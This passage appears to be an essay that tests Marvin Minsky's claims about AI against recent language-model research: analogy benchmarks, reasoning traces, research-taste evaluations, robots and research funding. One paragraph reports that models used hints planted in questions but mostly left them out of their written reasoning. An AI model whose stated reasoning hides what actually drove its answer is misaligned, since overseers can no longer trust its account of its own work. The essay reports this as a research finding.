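Minsky thought people solve most problems by analogy, and researchers have used analogies to test the keyword objection directly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and university students the same puzzles. In one type, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most of the tasks, which also included number patterns and pairs of words. The students were better at recognising which of two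 stories had the same causal structure as a third.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then shuffled the alphabet, showed the new order to people and three GPT models, and asked for the same kinds of change. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply. Webb and his colleagues replied that the models were failing to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which is a different skill from seeing the analogy. A version of GPT-4 that was allowed to write and run code to do the counting did about as well as people. This is a good answer for letter strings, but it means the original scores depended on a familiar alphabet.

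ConceptARC is a set of puzzles with coloured grids, in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In 2023 people solved 91 percent of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 33 percent of text versions. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that some reasoning models had caught up with people on the text versions. They also asked for the rule in words, and the models gave the intended rule much less often than people did. The models often relied on surface features that happened to produce the right grid.

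### What would separate understanding from success

The ConceptARC result shows that a correct answer can come from the wrong rule. Changing the problem so that the right and wrong rules give different answers can show which one a program used. Singh proposed something similar in 2005: scoring programs on how well they cope with mild changes to everyday scenes. He also wanted answers to be appropriate, not just true. For example, a man who is asked why he is climbing a ladder and says "to increase my height above the floor" has given a true answer that misses the point of the question.

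Minsky's string would make a good test of this kind. A string dyed red still can't push, but one that has been soaked and frozen stiff can, because it no longer bends. A program that has merely linked "string" with "can't push" will get the red string right and the frozen one wrong, while a program that uses Minsky's explanation will get both right. A few hundred such pairs, covering many subjects and written after the model finished training, would show which description fits. If the model did as well on the altered questions as on the originals, keyword matching would explain very little of its performance.

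The proofs of 2026 already rule out one version of it. Minsky suspected that programs which impressed the public were looking up answers in a list, and no list contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A sceptic can still say that skill in mathematics doesn't carry over to everyday knowledge about things like rain and string. That is a fair point about range, but it is the reverse of what people usually mean when they say a machine only appears to think.

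But sceptics should name their tests in advance. Martha Pollack, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, told Baard in 2003 that once researchers solve a problem, people stop counting the solution as AI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about colleagues who respond to each success by naming a new feat that would change their minds. Minsky at least said what he wanted machines to do, and they can now do much of it.

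## One method or many, robots, and funding

Machines can now do much of what Minsky wanted. He thought designers should build 20 or 30 methods into them, along with a manager to choose among the methods. Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that designers should leave such choices to learning. Current systems give some support to both views.

An AI agent in 2026 is usually a language model that can also search the web, run code and start other agents. GPT-4 matched people on analogies in a shuffled alphabet only when it could run code, and the mathematicians used Lean to check their proofs. This fits Minsky's matrix of problems, in which he assigned such exact work to logic. These agents use many methods, most of them built by hand, since people designed the search engines, calculators and proof checkers.

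Minsky expected programmers to write much of the manager. Instead, developers now describe each tool to the language model in ordinary text, and the model usually decides when to use it.

Adding more agents doesn't replace a manager. *Superminds Test* (2026) compared single models' answers with the joint answers of agents on MoltBook, a platform where AI agents comment on one another's posts and nobody assigns the work or picks the method. On a set of hard problems, GPT-5.2 alone got 7.0 percent right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 15.7 percent, and the MoltBook agents together did no better.

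### A change of approach, step by step

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a sample trace of a model solving x² − 5x − 14 = 0. The model tries completing the square, which proves awkward, then switches to factoring and gets (x − 7)(x + 2) = 0, so x is 7 or −2.

A critic-selector machine might switch methods as follows. Completing the square produces (x − 5/2)² = 81/4, and a critic that detects messy expressions counts the fractions as evidence of trouble. With enough evidence, it triggers a selector, which turns off the processes for completing the square and turns on those for factoring. The machine then makes a new critic that recognises this kind of equation and connects it to factoring, so that next time it starts by factoring.

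A reasoning model's version reads much the same. It writes down the fractions, then writes that they are awkward. The model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own words, so after that it is likely to try a new method, and it begins to factor.

But the same network does the algebra, writes the complaint and chooses the new method, so there is no separate critic whose rule a programmer could read or correct. The abandoned attempt also stays in the text and can still influence the answer. Working on the problem doesn't change the network's connection strengths, so unless the model saves notes or someone retrains it, it is just as likely to start the next equation the awkward way.

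The learning happens earlier, during training, when the model writes many attempts at each problem and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If changing method at the right moment helps, the model will do it more often, even though nobody has written a rule for it.

### Societies of thought

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, where they cite Minsky's *The Society of Mind* as a forerunner of their idea. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to ordinary models that only follow instructions, then had another language model label the written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was 21 percentage points more likely to shift perspective than DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, on the same problem and with reasoning of similar length. For the other reasoning model, QwQ-32B, the difference was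 38 points.

They also intervened in a smaller model, where they found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They amplified it while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and the model checked its work and backtracked more. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy only to 23.8 percent, so the model had made little use of it before.

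Finally, they trained a small model on Countdown, with 90 percent of the reward for a correct answer and 10 percent for the right format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent in 250 steps. The model's reasoning began to include self-questioning and competing approaches, although neither was rewarded. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them.

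Some hand-made structure helped. Models first trained on written dialogues between several problem-solvers learned faster than models trained on a single voice. In one model family, the dialogue-trained models reached 40 percent at step 150, compared with 18 percent for the single-voice models. In the other family, a model without such preparation eventually caught up, as Sutton would have expected.

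All of this is good evidence that a general training method can produce self-questioning. It is weaker evidence that such a method can produce Minsky's many ways to think. He meant these to use different representations, such as a diagram instead of a sentence, whereas two voices in a text may disagree while both are doing arithmetic.

### When switching helps

Changing method is useful only if the solver has a reason to change. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) proves that switching after a failure helps when the failure is evidence that the current approach is worse than the alternatives. Suppose one approach works 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent. A solver picks one at random and fails. The chance that it picked the worse approach is now 80 percent, so trying the same approach again would succeed 32 percent of the time, while switching would succeed 68 percent.

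If the solver picks the better approach first 90 percent of the time, then after one failure, staying with that approach succeeds 62 percent of the time and switching succeeds 38 percent. The more reliable the solver's first choice is, the longer it should keep trying that approach before switching.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models trained on the written reasoning of other models and found that their choice of strategy depended more on irrelevant words in the question than on the structure of the problem. On arithmetic with unfamiliar rules, they mostly worked straight through without checking. Forcing them to backtrack, for instance by starting the answer with "Okay", improved performance by up to 60 percent on these problems but made it worse on factual questions. A hand-written critic that distinguished the two kinds of question would have helped, and this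 is about the best evidence for Minsky's manager.

Other models switch approaches too often. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that models like OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, changed approach more often in wrong answers to hard mathematics problems than in right ones. According to *SmartSwitch* (2025), such models often drop a promising line before exploring it properly. Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors, so the correlation between them doesn't show whether one causes the other. *SteadyThought* (2026) uses more training, rather than written rules, to discourage only the unnecessary switches.

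### Choosing the next experiment

Research is a harder test of a manager because each failed experiment wastes hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models decide what to try next on eight unpublished AI research tasks. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours on one graphics processor. The study compares the model's results with the best human attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts who worked under the same conditions.

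The score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1 had scored 0.07. Since December 2025 the best scores have doubled about every three months.

The models still lacked habits that Minsky would have put into critics. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, and it rarely abandoned an idea midway.

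Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a hand-written rule on an older model, Opus 5.0. The rule required the model to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or the current experiment had finished. The model started writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the rule may have had no effect.

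The researchers found no invented components in the 540 model submissions they classified or in the human ones, most of which combined known techniques. A bigger limitation is that every task came with a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Models look weaker when they have to judge which problems or proposals are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but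 mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models' proposals with the papers researchers went on to publish. The models matched the papers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

### What models know about their own thinking

Kim and colleagues' small model learned to question itself during training, which is close to the knowledge about thinking that Minsky said AI lacked in 2007. He also wanted a machine to know what it was doing while it was doing it. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) explains that Minsky's reflective layer works from short-term records of what the lower layers did.

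The steps a reasoning model writes are an imperfect record of its reasoning because they can leave out the real cause of an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in the questions. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their traces. EM-ONE worked from a record of the reasoning itself, whereas a model that rereads its written steps won't find a hint it left out of them.

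Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also tested whether models can directly detect their internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern to a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

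Shashwat Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this is self-monitoring. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, but nobody tampered with its internals. Four open models often reported tampering anyway. The models seem to have detected something odd without identifying its source.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in training, the model's accuracy was 11.1 percent, no better than chance, while a simple classifier reading its activity identified the sentence 98.3 percent of the time. The model later reached 89.6 percent. However, a similar classifier scored 37.2 percent on an untrained network with random connection strengths. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a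 model could find it without being able to inspect the rest of its computation.

A problem-solver would benefit more from knowing when it is likely to be wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten fairly small models how likely they were to answer a question correctly. The models' estimates had almost no correlation with their actual accuracy (0.04), and special training raised the correlation to 0.73. On topics far from the training questions, though, the trained confidence mostly reflected how consistently a model would give the same answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. A critic built on that signal would miss confident mistakes, the kind a problem-solver most needs to catch.

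*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) disagrees, arguing that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies and acquired it without anyone training them for it. But it also found that the ability did not transfer easily from one task to another. No machine yet has a reliable view of its own reasoning.

### An experiment that would decide

Someone could test Minsky's two proposals separately by giving one reasoning model a mixed set of problems covering proofs, stories, household physics, and plans. They would first remove its tools one at a time and measure how much its performance drops. They would then restore the tools and compare three ways of choosing among them, each with the same computing budget: the model's own judgment, a hand-written set of critics and selectors, and random choice.

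If performance drops sharply without the tools, that would support Minsky's claim that many methods are needed. If the hand-written critics beat the model's own judgment, that would support his claim about the manager. The researchers should then repeat the test on the next, stronger model, because Sutton's argument allows for an early advantage that fades.

Jaffe and Sherburn have run a small part of this. They removed their hand-built division of labour and let Claude Opus 4.8 design experiments and write code as a single agent. It scored 0.80, against 0.84 with the division. The interval for the ratio is 0.69 to 1.67, so there could be a substantial effect in either direction. Both arrangements had the same kinds of tools, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the tools contribute.

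### "Stupid little robots"

Minsky also disagreed with the robot builders about what to work on first. In the 2003 Wired News article, Baard also quotes him calling "these stupid little robots" the worst fad in AI. He complained that graduate students were wasting three years of their lives soldering and repairing robots instead of making them smart. Minsky had done this kind of work himself, designing and building robotic hands at MIT.

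Rodney Brooks, who invented the Roomba vacuum cleaner and directed the MIT laboratory that Minsky had cofounded, suspected the criticism was meant for him. He replied that robotics was driving some of the advances in computer vision and other kinds of machine intelligence. Sensors had become cheaper and more sophisticated, so robots could carry plenty of them. He also disputed Minsky's emphasis on common sense, arguing that people have "many layers of intelligence that don't require introspection". His laboratory was building Cog, a robot that its engineers hoped would become self-aware by sensing its own actions and learning what they caused.

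Capable language models came before capable general-purpose robots. The leap in computer vision in 2012 came from labelled photographs, not robots. Language models were then used to improve robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind further trained networks that had learned from text and images on the web, so that they could control a robot arm. The result, RT-2, succeeded at 62 percent of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor.

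One reason for this order is the supply of examples. People had already written trillions of words, but somebody has to operate a robot to record examples of its actions. Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-2's predecessor.

This favours Minsky on what to do first, though Brooks had a point about unspoken skill. A model can describe how to fold a shirt long before a robot can fold one. Brooks's Roomba had been cleaning floors since 2002 with almost no common sense.

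The helper Minsky wanted for old people has been slower to arrive. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid home robot. The company planned to have a remote human operator take over chores that Neo couldn't do. In a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal, with an operator in control, Neo took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Household robots may well have improved since then, but a fair test in late 2026 would still have to count how often a person controls the robot.

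### Funding people

Minsky blamed funding agencies for some of AI's trouble. He told Discover that they wanted researchers to say exactly what they would do in each month of a contract, whereas the National Science Foundation had once been able to "fund people rather than proposals". In *What I think is wrong with modern research*, a Web of Stories recording from January 2011, he remembered National Institutes of Health grants that lasted five or even ten years, and said that by then people had to write a new proposal every year.

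Minsky's ideal was Bell Labs, where he spent the summer of 1952 with John McCarthy, another founder of AI. The company designed its telephones to last about 40 years, and the two men were told to work on things that might take that long, not on anything they could finish sooner.

The best case for his view comes from the neural-network researchers he had dismissed. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a programme on neural computation under Geoffrey Hinton. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two other leaders of the later revival. The programme supported a small group who wanted to pursue an unfashionable idea together. They had other backers too. The acknowledgements in Hinton's 2006 paper on training deep networks name Canada's science research council, a British charity called the Gatsby Foundation, and his Canada Research Chair, a government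 award that supports a senior professor for seven years at a time.

Long-term support for researchers kept work on neural networks going, and companies paid to scale it up once it succeeded. After Hinton's group won the image-recognition contest in 2012, Google bought his three-person company for a reported 44 million dollars. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, much of it for computing.

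One success can't show that funding people is generally better, because researchers who had seven years of comfortable funding and found nothing are mostly forgotten. Minsky got a five-year timetable with the Mind Machine Project in 2009. Choosing whom to fund is also a problem. In 2007 Minsky thought the whole neural-network field was making little progress, so a funder who took his advice would probably have turned Hinton down.
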